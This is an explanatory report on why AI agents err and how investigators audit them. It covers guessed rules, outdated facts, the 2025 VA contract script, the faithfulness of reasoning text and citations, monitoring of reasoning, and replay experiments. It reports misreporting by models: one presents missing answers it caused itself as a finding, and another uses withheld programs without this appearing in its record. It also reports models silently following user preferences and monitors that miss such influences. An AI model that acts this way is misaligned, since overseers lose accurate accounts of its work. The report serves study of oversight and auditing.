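|---|---|---|
| Faulty recording: is anything wrong? | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Clean recording: is anything wrong? | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Clean recording: a colleague is convinced that it is corrupted, so find the fault | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

An agent that keeps searching until it finds a fault will always be right when a recording is faulty, so the problem showed up only on the clean ones.

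The results without thresholds depended partly on luck. A version that also lacked instructions for the programs did better on the two questions about clean recordings, with 5 and 9 correct answers out of ten. The researchers suggest it may have happened to choose better thresholds.

Given the thresholds, the agent scored perfectly in 78 of 80 runs across eight tasks, so the missing rule explains most of its errors. But a rule is not always enough. When the agent had to say which faults occurred and when, the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.80 even with the thresholds, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored 1.00.

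Hildenbrand and colleagues also asked an agent to design a structure that blocks sound, allowing it up to 60 simulations per design. It submitted one design that missed its target by half a decibel, even though it had 53 simulations left. The task had no rule for when to stop before that limit, but a person might have assumed that falling just short was a reason to continue.

### Facts that have gone out of date

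The listing for Hall A was accurate until the lift broke. An agent may not be able to tell that a page like this is old, especially if it has no date. Finding a second page from the same period would make the agent more confident without correcting the mistake.

Agents also produce outdated material themselves. In one of the two imperfect runs with thresholds, the agent abandoned an attempt at the task but left its files in a workspace that several sub-agents shared, and some of this material ended up in the final answer. This had little effect on the average score for that task, which stayed at 0.996. In the other run, the agent lost the results it had recorded and reported all 50 recordings as faulty, although half were clean.

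Long-term memory creates a similar risk, because a stored fact may contradict a newer file. Hildenbrand and colleagues put a corrupted table of thresholds into the agent's memory while leaving the correct table in its files. When the instructions mentioned both sources equally, the agent relied on the correct table alone in 25 of 30 runs, the corrupted one alone in 4, and both in 1. When the instructions recommended the file, it used the correct table in all 30 runs. When the researchers raised the reasoning setting instead, without a recommendation, the agent consulted both tables in 11 runs, but its answers were no better overall.

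The corrupted table had never been correct, but an outdated table would leave the agent with the same choice. The simplest remedy is to tell the agent which source is current, but this works only if someone keeps that source up to date.

### The Veterans Affairs contract review of 2025

In February 2025, President Trump ordered US government agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, had tens of thousands of contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote a script that used older OpenAI models to identify contracts the VA could cancel. He had no experience in health care or government, and he finished the first version of the script on his second day.

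ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, obtained the code and reported in June 2025 that the script had flagged more than 2,000 contracts, which Lavingia called "munchable". The script put every contract through the same two steps, so it was not an agent. First, a model extracted details such as the contract's value. Then a model decided whether the VA could do without it.

The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document. One contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. The model marked every field in its summary of that contract "not found" and flagged it for cancellation. Its stated reason was that it had no evidence of a clinical purpose and was assuming the services were administrative. It treated missing information as a reason to cancel, although the contract described the lifts as critical safety devices.

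Some of the documents were outdated and gave misleadingly large amounts. In other cases, the model picked the wrong number from the page. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Public databases already had the correct values.

The model also had no usable rule. Lavingia instructed it to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but did not explain how the VA worked or which contracts federal law required. ProPublica's analysis of the instructions describes one flagged contract that provided internet connections. The model's stated reasons were that this service was several layers removed from clinical care and that VA staff could probably provide it themselves. That decision looks reasonable if judged only against the instructions, but a hospital cannot operate without the internet. The instructions had been clarified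 in response to earlier mistakes only where the model had flagged too few contracts.

Lavingia gave the list to VA employees and said no contract ended without human review. He acknowledged errors in the contract values but said VA staff later corrected them. The department said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. But many VA employees told ProPublica they could not see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one internal email limited them to 255 characters.

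ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. This does not prove that the script caused the cancellations, because the reviewers may have had their own reasons. Members of Congress struggled to find out more. ProPublica later reported that Democratic members of a Senate committee had counted 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than the department's own lists showed. It also reported that two senators had written to the VA's inspector general to ask for an investigation.

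The script's models were already old in 2025. A current model would probably misread fewer contract values, but no model can take into account pages it isn't given.

### Do current models still do this?

The firm Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience that measures how often models guess when they do not know a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of a model's failures to answer correctly that were guesses rather than admissions that it did not know. In November 2026, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, according to the firm's article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Its October article on Gemini 4 Carbon gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

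These rates are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly. If a model answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% would mean about 24 wrong answers among the other 40, while a rate of 4% would mean about two. A model with a high rate can still know a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra got more facts right than any model except Claude Fable 5.2. An organisation that chose a model for its knowledge alone could therefore end up with one that often guesses. Agents can search for what they do not know, so the test is only an indirect guide to what happens when a search fails, as it did for the youth price.

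Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models complete tasks drawn from the research group Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

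Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that an earlier round in October used 11 tasks and six models. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) define a score as the share of the grading criteria that a piece of work meets, and explain that only a score of 100% would make it safe to hand the task over. Epoch had already removed one task, basic chart-making, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt.

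Two failures in the October round resemble the mechanisms above. In one, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. The answers really were missing, and the agent had counted them, so a reader could have accepted the finding without suspecting that the agent had caused it.

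In the other case, Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics and had to design a new one in the same style. It produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. The examples followed a rule about how much to leave out, but the model had to infer it.

Epoch's scores measure the overall quality of the work, so they don't show how many failures came from guesses or missing rules. Two commentators who tried the November models had different impressions. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged that the remaining weaknesses of Claude Fable 5.2 were no longer simple errors or hallucinations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what the user wanted. If both are right, better models will make fewer plain mistakes,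 and unstated preferences and unwritten rules will account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

### Are these just ordinary errors?

People also guess prices, skim contracts and rely on old notes. West Midlands Police gave the wrong number of officers in Amsterdam, and that error did not come from Copilot. One could argue that agents' errors therefore need no special explanation, and that organisations can handle them like employees' mistakes.

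This is largely true of how the errors arise, since none of the five mechanisms is unique to AI. Many of the remedies are familiar, such as reading the whole contract or asking customers where they live. Agents can also report their own work accurately. In all twelve runs of the sound-blocking task, the agent correctly stated whether its design had met the target, because it could compare a number from the simulations with the target.

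The errors are harder to find, however, when people cannot see how the agent reached its answer. A saving of $90 looks the same whether the agent found the youth price or made it up. Hildenbrand and colleagues found the invented thresholds because they had the logs, but a customer who received only a list of faults would have had no reason to suspect that the thresholds were invented. When a provider withholds the model's reasoning, even someone with the rest of the trace may not be able to tell whether the agent found something or guessed it.

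A full trace is also limited because it mainly records what an agent did. Several of the errors in this section came from something the agent did not do, such as ticking a box or scrolling to a section. The trace may contain no step at which the agent decided that the family lived outside Washington. Records can also omit actions the agent did take. In one acoustics run, Hildenbrand and colleagues had withheld the fault-detection programs, but the agent found copies in the file system and ran them. The run's record did not list any use of these programs.

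Automation also repeats the same error. Lavingia's script cut off every document at the same point, whereas a hundred people skimming contracts would probably miss different things, and some would read to the end. Repeated errors can be easier to spot than scattered ones. Anyone who saw the whole list would find it strange that 1,100 contracts were listed at exactly $34 million each, but an employee defending a single contract would see only one large number.

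A reviewer who starts from the agent's answer is likely to check the facts in it and overlook the ones it leaves out. It is safer to list what the decision depends on before reading the trace. For the aquarium, that list would include the family's address and the days they plan to visit, neither of which appears in the question.

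## Do an agent's explanations and citations show what drove its decision?

Someone who wants to know why the charity's agent chose Hall A will probably start with what the agent itself wrote about the choice. The agent may offer:

- *reasoning text*, the working notes that the model writes before it answers or calls a tool;
- an *explanation*, which it writes afterwards, either in its report or when the user asks why;
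- *citations*, which link statements in the report to sources.

An explanation is *faithful* if it names what influenced the decision. An input influenced the decision if the decision would have been different without it. Influence is different from support, which means giving good reason to believe a claim. Wang and colleagues point out that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting any claim.

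### How the real influence drops out

Suppose the agent searches the charity's email for the date of the event and finds a message from the chair saying she has always liked Hall A. Without the message, the agent would have picked another hall, but its reasoning text reads: "Hall A seats 120 and is close to the station. Book it."

All of that is true, and the model wrote it before booking. But the email is in the context, so it can affect the choice directly, without the model mentioning it. The model may even have chosen an action before it started writing. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) looks for signs of this in the activations that precede the reasoning text.

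An explanation is a further step away from the decision. If the charity later asks why the agent chose Hall A, the model has to answer a new question, and it may no longer have access to its original reasoning. OpenAI tells developers who use its open-weight model gpt-oss to drop the reasoning from the context once the model has given its final answer. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes a similar practice for the older models o3 and o4-mini. The model can still see the listing and the booking, so it can construct good reasons for the choice, as could a colleague who took over the file. Models learned to explain themselves from text by people who were giving their own reasons, so a reconstructed explanation sounds the same as a remembered one.

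An agent may also mention evidence that did not affect its decision. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) withheld the decisive evidence from agents in simulated workplaces, and the agents sometimes acted anyway. If the charity's agent would have booked Hall A without looking at the calendar, its remark that the date was free does not explain the booking.

Citations can go wrong in a similar way. A model may write a sentence from what it learned in training and then attach whichever page looks closest to what it wrote.

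### The hint test

Researchers usually test whether reasoning text is faithful by planting an influence and looking for it:

1. They ask a model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. They count how often the reasoning text in those cases mentions the hint.

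If 40 of 100 answers switch, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40, the score is 25%. Models do not always answer the same question the same way, so researchers also have to allow for answers that would have changed without the hint.

A low score is more informative than a high one because it shows that the reasoning leaves out a real influence, the hint. Reasoning that mentions the hint may still leave out other influences that nobody planted.

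Anthropic researchers applied the test to reasoning models in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Among cases where a model had used the hint, the share in which its reasoning mentioned the hint was often below 20%, according to *Mind the GAP* (2026). Later results vary widely. In *Lie to Me* (2026), that share ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

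Part of that spread may come from the marking, which depends on what counts as mentioning a hint. When a Sonnet model marked the answers, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think scored 81% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%. A two-stage marking procedure reversed their order, giving OLMo 72% and DeepSeek-R1 95% for the same answers.

The most recent results for a leading closed model come from its developer, OpenAI, in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In these tests, a second model reads the reasoning and judges, among other things, whether an added hint influenced the answer. Across the tests, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less revealing than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because it was shorter and sometimes almost empty.

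Length was not the only cause. On a set of health questions called Patient Opinion, the added material shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. Its final answers still acknowledged the material more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. A model's explanations can become more open while its reasoning text becomes less so, which means a good result for one is weak evidence about the other.

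### Influences that arrive through a tool

Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but agents get much of their information through tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters which way the hint arrives.

The researchers gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They also included text that revealed which side the user preferred, and put identical text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. In some versions the text was a plain summary of the preference, and in others it was raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

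They counted only cases in which the model took no firm side when it had no information about the user. An AI judge read the answer alone and recorded whether it took the user's side. Separately, the judge read the reasoning alone and recorded whether the model had stated an intention to tailor its answer. Requiring a stated intention is stricter than the usual hint test, which a model would pass by mentioning the preference in passing.

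The two judgements combine in a formula:

*u* = *f*(1 − *v*)

Here *f* is the share of answers that follow the preference, *v* is the share of those answers whose reasoning states the intention to tailor the answer to it, and *u* is the share of all answers that follow the preference without stating that intention in their reasoning. If half of the answers follow the preference and 60% of those state the intention, *u* is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

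All 15 models stated the intention in their reasoning less often when the preference came from a tool result. The difference in *v* ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. OLMo rarely followed a preference from a tool result, so it had few silent cases despite the large difference. But *u* was also higher for tool results in every model, by 3 to 21 points. At the lower of its two reasoning settings, DeepSeek V4 Pro silently followed the preference in about a quarter of cases where it had to infer that preference from raw material in a tool result.

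Gema and colleagues then instructed the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and to state how that information had shaped the answer. This narrowed the difference in *u* between the two routes for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the narrowing was not an improvement, because it came mainly from the models more often following preferences in the user's message without saying so. Telling the models that a monitoring system would read their reasoning changed the difference by at most 7 points.

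The charity's agent is in much the same position when it finds the chair's email, although the experiment was simpler than a real run because the researchers wrote the tool call themselves and each model only had to continue from the result. A second AI judge found more statements of intent in every model, but the same overall pattern. Tailoring is not always a fault, since the charity might want its chair's taste to count. But if the charity had asked for an impartial comparison of halls, it would need to know about the email, and reasoning text is least likely to reveal an influence that comes through a tool result.

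### Does the cited source support the claim?

A reader can check a citation without knowing anything about the model, by opening the page and comparing it with the sentence. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, automated this check for 14 models answering 130 research questions. Their software extracted each cited sentence and fetched the page. It tested whether the link worked, and AI judges then decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. These are some of the results:

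| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a link and finds a page on the right subject has therefore learned little about whether the claim is sound.

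More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many passages.

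These figures may exaggerate the problem. The software treats a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, so a source can fail because of a sentence the model never cited it for. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. The researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand to calibrate it, and newer models have since replaced most of the ones they tested.

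Some citations are unsupported because the model received only part of the document, as with the missed recipes and hospital contracts. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small research agent that received roughly the first 400 characters of each source. Raising this limit to 1,500 characters increased the share of cited claims supported by their sources from 45% to 58%.

### Did the agent use the source it cites?

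A source may fully support a claim yet have played no part in producing it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation faithful only if the source supports the statement and the model relied on it. The paper introduced a test of reliance, which Khan and Bhuyan repeated with an extra control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026).

A model answers a question using five passages and ends each sentence with one citation. Researchers then copy four consecutive words from one of its sentences into a passage that it did not cite for that sentence, and run the model again to see whether the citation moves.

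In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

The altered passage contains part of the answer, so there is some basis for citing it. But the model had reached the same answer before those words were added, so it did not need them.

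The citation moved for 14.0% of 371 claims in one set of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 9.1% and 14.8% in two others. In a set based on other web pages, it moved for 2.9% of 864 claims. The researchers set the model to give the same output whenever it received the same text, so chance did not cause these moves. The test can also miss unfaithful citations, because the citation would stay where it was if the model could answer from its training and cited the best match both times.

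Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on three search agents that other teams had trained from this model by rewarding correct answers. None clearly improved on the original. The study could detect a change of about seven percentage points but might have missed a smaller one. The agents were given fixed passages instead of searching for themselves, and at seven billion parameters they are tiny by current standards. The result shows that training an agent to find right answers does not necessarily teach it to cite what it used, but it cannot be used to estimate how often today's commercial products do so.

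A citation to a source the agent did not use can still help a reader check a fact, but it can mislead someone investigating a bad booking. A reader can rely on the council's access register to find out whether Hall A has step-free access, even if the agent never used it. But if the agent based its decision on an advertisement and cited the register afterwards, correcting the register would not prevent the next mistake.

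### What users can see

Few users can check their agent's reasoning text, because Anthropic and OpenAI give customers at most a summary of it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google's cloud service shows the full reasoning in its own console but returns only a signed code to customers' programs.

A summary of the model's reasoning makes an omission harder to interpret. If the summary does not mention the chair's email, either the model never wrote about the email or the summariser left it out. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that a summary may also remove hesitation and changes of mind, which a reader needs to judge how firm a conclusion was. Their experiments used only raw reasoning, so they did not measure how often this happens.

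Customers therefore depend on what developers publish about faithfulness. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to October. OpenAI and Anthropic report some tests of faithfulness but measure it differently, and Google DeepMind does not report such tests systematically. None of the three publishes what the reviewers consider a full set, which would combine:

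- hint tests;
- tests that alter the reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it;
- tests that reword the reasoning, in case its exact wording carries hidden information.

Developers have reason to withhold the raw reasoning, because competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman propose giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers. Several developers set a precedent in early 2026 by sharing raw reasoning with the evaluator METR in a pilot assessment.

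### Why imperfect reasoning text can still help

A *monitor*, meaning a person or a second model that looks for problems in an agent's work, needs only enough clues in the text, not a complete account.

Hard tasks are the most likely to leave such clues, because a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. If a problem takes many steps, each depending on the one before, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into reasoning text to see whether they carry through to the answer, and finds that the role of the text depends on the task's difficulty.

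In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, monitors that could read the agent's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and final output. They generally did better still when the reasoning was longer. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI said its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. This is the company's own estimate, because the monitor was not running at the time.

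The advantage of reading the reasoning can be much smaller. Gema and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna to identify answers that a model had tailored to the user. Its score was the probability that it rated a tailored answer as more suspicious than an untailored one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the reasoning text, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73. The reasoning added at most 0.02 when the user's preference was in their message, and no detectable amount when the preference came from a tool. An older monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly from the reasoning in both cases.

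The kind of task may explain much of the difference. In the aquarium example, an agent has to multiply and add several prices, so it will probably write them down, and a reader can then spot a guessed one. The agent has no need to write down that it is treating the family as living outside Washington, or favouring the hall that the chair likes, because neither takes any calculation. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that their results might differ on tasks where using the preference took several steps of reasoning.

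A monitor can misjudge the relevant text even when it has access to it. Li and colleagues had a jury of three OpenAI models, the newest of them GPT-5.4, judge security analyses by the model DeepSeek-14B. The jurors saw the program code, DeepSeek-14B's reasoning and answer, and a reference answer. Their verdicts of correct, partially correct or incorrect matched the human labels in 42% of cases, whereas calling every analysis correct would have matched 53%. In one analysis, DeepSeek-14B argued that a hidden character in a piece of text would make a program write past the end of its memory. The jury unanimously accepted this, but the overflow could not happen because the functions involved all stop at that character.

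The argument from hard tasks also weakens as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found a large increase in the tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without any reasoning text. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, though the model's reasoning is still readable. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its own most powerful models.

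Reasoning text is most useful to a reviewer as a source of leads. For example, the words "assuming non-resident prices" give the reviewer an assumption to check. But the chair's email may have affected the choice of hall even if the text doesn't mention it. To find out, the reviewer would have to run the agent again without the email and see whether the choice changes.

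## Can experiments on the agent show what drove its decision?

In a *replay*, an investigator restores the agent to a recorded point in its run, changes one thing, and lets it continue to see whether the decision changes. For example, the investigator could run the charity's agent again without the chair's email. An investigator with access to the model's weights can also experiment on its activations. Both methods can reveal influences that the agent's own explanation leaves out.

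### Replaying a run without one source

In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) replayed the runs of a small search agent based on Qwen2.5-7B. One question asked for the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. The agent first found a passage naming the governor as Linda Lingle, then searched for her name and found her party. The first passage does not mention a party, so a reader comparing it with the answer would think it irrelevant, but without it the agent had no name to search for.

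The researchers deleted 23,322 documents from the search results, one at a time, and reran everything that followed each deletion. In about 37% of cases the agent did worse on a score that combined the quality of its answer and its next search with the number of searches it needed. But they reran the agent only once per deletion, and on average the answers got very slightly better when a document was missing. Many of the individual changes may therefore be due to chance variation between runs.

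Such accidents are common because models do not reliably produce the same output from the same prompt. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites a test in which one prompt, sent 1,000 times with the randomness setting at zero, produced 80 different outputs. They were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged because the exact arithmetic depended on how busy the server was. In an agent's run, one different word in a search query can lead to different pages and a different decision.

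An investigator therefore has to compare how often each decision occurs. Suppose the charity's agent books Hall A in 16 of 20 runs with the email and 7 of 20 without it. The estimated effect of the email is the difference between the two probabilities:

0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45, or 45 percentage points

With *n* runs per condition, the standard error of the difference is approximately

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

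which is 0.14 here. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 18 to 72 points. The email very probably influenced the choice, but its effect could be modest or very large. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many runs. If the counts had been 14 and 10, the interval would have run from −10 to 50 points, and the investigator could not have ruled out that the email made no difference.

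When there are only a few runs, finding no difference between actions is weak evidence that the choice didn't matter. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) used as few as three runs per action. At each of 1,184 steps, every run failed whichever action the agent took, but these results could rule out only differences in failure rate of more than 63 percentage points. If an agent never chose Hall A in 20 runs, the true probability of it choosing Hall A could still be as high as 14%.

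The agent sometimes chose Hall A without the email, so the replays also can't show whether the original booking depended on it. If the email never discouraged the agent from choosing Hall A, about 0.45/0.80, or 56%, of the Hall A bookings made with the email depended on it.

### Making the comparison fair

The 20 runs with the email are as necessary as the 20 without it, because the agent redoes every later step in any replay, and the outcome can change even if the investigator altered nothing important. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that an irrelevant early step can therefore appear to matter. Mahale demonstrates this with an artificial four-step process. When he compares the reruns with the single original run, redoing an irrelevant first step appears to have exactly the same effect as redoing the search that decides the outcome.

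*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) builds this control into a benchmark. Its agents handle refunds, recalls and stock in a simulated online shop. After an agent fails, another model reads the whole run and proposes one replacement action. The researchers restore the shop to its state before that step, carry out the new action and let the original agent continue, five times in all. They measure the effect of the replacement as the success rate of these runs minus that of five others in which the agent's original action was repeated.

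On 62 failures that the agents rarely recovered from on their own, replacements proposed by Grok 4.7 raised the success rate by 51.3 points. This was the largest gain among 13 models, but the differences between them were too small to rank them. A replacement can succeed without correcting the original mistake. For example, an agent that misread the refund policy early on might recover if it reread the policy much later.

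The investigator must also decide what to put in the email's place. Mahale avoids removing steps because the agent wouldn't normally encounter a run with a step missing. If a search reports one matching email and then shows nothing, the gap might affect the agent. A cleaner test would be to substitute an email in which the chair expresses no preference. Using one that praises Hall B would instead test whether the agent follows the chair's taste.

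One action can also contain several decisions, as *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) observes. The booking fixed a hall, a date and a deposit. The email may have determined the choice of hall without affecting the date, so the investigator has to specify which decision the replay is testing.

### When two sources are each enough

Suppose the listing and the council's access register both say that Hall A is step-free, and the agent needs to read this only once. Its booking probabilities might be:

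| Sources available | Probability of booking Hall A |
|---|---|
| Listing and register | 95% |
| Listing only | 95% |
| Register only | 95% |
| Neither | 10% |

Removing either source alone doesn't change the probability, but removing both lowers it by 85 percentage points. An investigator who removed one source at a time would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored both.

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in long documents. A report may, for example, state a figure in a chart and repeat it in the summary. In one standard set of questions, about a fifth concerned a fact that also appeared outside the place marked as its source. Among questions about financial reports, about half did.

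They then covered parts of the pages with grey boxes. GPT-6.1 Sol had correctly answered 32 questions about facts that appeared more than once. It still got 94% of these right when the researchers covered the marked source, but only 53% when they covered every copy they knew of. The drop would probably have been larger if some facts had not remained visible in a figure or logo. Three smaller models showed the same pattern. As Yuan and colleagues stress, these tests show that the answers depended on the fact, but not which copy a model read.

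The model's training can also act as a second source, which an investigator cannot delete. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared open-weight models before and after training them on the material in some of the passages in their context. The passages supported the answers equally well before and after the training, but four methods of measuring influence ranked them differently afterward. A low score could mean that a passage was irrelevant or that the model already knew its content.

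The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, can be used to divide the credit between the sources. It is the average change each source makes across every order in which the sources can be added. If the listing is added first, the probability rises from 10% to 95%, and adding the register changes nothing. If the register is added first, it accounts for the whole increase. Each source is therefore credited with 42.5 percentage points.

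Shapley values also help with the opposite problem, in which an outcome needs two things together. If the agent books Hall A only when it knows that the hall is both step-free and free on the day, removing either fact removes the whole effect, so the separate effects add up to twice the total. Shapley values instead give each fact half the effect. Shah tested this on an artificial process that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and almost zero for an irrelevant third step, so their sum was close to the correct total of 0.91. But the equal split is only a rule for dividing credit, and doesn't mean that the agent relied half on the listing and half on the register.

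### Removing random sets of sources

With 30 sources there are over a billion possible combinations, so nobody can test them all. ContextCite, a method from 2024, tests a random sample. As *SelfCite* (2025) describes it, the method:

1. removes a random set of sources, giving each one an even chance of staying;
2. measures how probable the model's original response is given the sources that remain;
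3. repeats this many times and fits a simple formula to the results.

The formula is

score = *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

*v*ᵢ is 1 if source *i* is present and 0 if it is absent, *w*ᵢ is the estimated influence of that source, and *b* is the score with no sources. The score is the probability of the original response, converted to a scale with no upper or lower limit. The fitting procedure sets most of the weights to zero. According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), this lets the method work with fewer trials than there are sources, because a model often relies on only a few sources.

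A quarter of the trials would remove both the listing and the register, so this method would show that they matter. But a formula that adds up separate effects cannot represent the fact that either one is enough. If fitted directly to the probabilities in the table, it would give each source 42.5 points and predict a 116% chance of booking Hall A when both are present. Converting the probabilities prevents impossible predictions, but the formula still assumes that the listing has the same effect with or without the register. When Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on repeated facts, the marked source received about a third of the score it would have had as the only source. All the copies together scored about as much as a single source normally would.

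Later methods mostly try to reduce the number of trials. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* introduces AT2, which learns to use the model's attention, the weights with which it draws on earlier text, to predict the effects of removing parts of that text. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of model evaluations needed to estimate the effect of removing each part of a prompt need not grow with the prompt's length. However, halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles that number. The proof assumes that the model's output responds smoothly as parts of the prompt fade out, and the researchers tested the method on a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The method also estimates the effect of removing one part at a time, so even a perfect estimate would be zero for both the listing and the register.

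Another difficulty is that agents write much of their own context. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline agent that promised a customer a full refund from travel insurance. An ordinary attribution method traced the promise to the most recent tool result, which confirmed the cancellation but did not mention insurance. Tokengeist applies the same kind of method repeatedly to find what each intermediate message was based on. It traced the promise to the agent's earlier judgement that the customer was eligible, and from there to the illness the customer had reported and the insurance entry in the booking.

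This raised the share of original sources found in one set of conversations from 18% to 87% when used with the two strongest underlying methods. Language models wrote most of the reference answers, and people checked a sample. The agent in those conversations was GPT-4.1, a closed model, so Tang and colleagues had open-weight models read its transcripts instead. The result therefore shows where the information in a message could have come from, but not necessarily what GPT-4.1 relied on.

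In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for what influenced actions that would not be recognized as errors. In one case, a customer asked about a late delivery and the agent issued a refund. The researchers revealed the history to the model one item at a time and measured how much each item raised the probability of the refund. They traced the refund to a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings. They tested only eight cases, all of which they had constructed themselves. The scores also depend on the order of events, so if the agent read the listing before the register, the method would attribute the decision almost entirely to the listing.

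### What a replay costs, and what it cannot repeat

Testing 30 sources separately, with 20 runs for each and 20 more as a control, takes 620 runs. Testing every pair would add 8,700. Investigators can save money by starting each replay just before the agent reads the source, and by testing only the sources they already suspect. ContextCite is cheaper because it scores the original response without generating a new run, but it needs the probabilities that the model assigns to that response. Anyone can compute these for an open-weight model, but the provider of a closed model may not supply them.

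Websites create a different problem, because the agent may search for something new once the email is removed. An investigator can give it the pages recorded in the original run, but the recording has no result for a new search, and the live web may have changed since then. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues avoided this by using a fixed copy of Wikipedia, while Canale and Soulis used a simulated shop that they could restore exactly. Few organisations have such a copy of the environment their agents work in, and building one would depend on what their logs record.

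Some actions also cannot be repeated safely. If the charity ran its agent 40 more times, it could end up paying 40 more deposits. To study the choice of hall, the investigator can stop each run when the agent tries to submit the booking form and count the attempt as the decision. To study what happens afterwards, someone has to write a simulated booking system. Shah's demonstrations likewise use imitation tools, and his method does not cover real tools with side effects.

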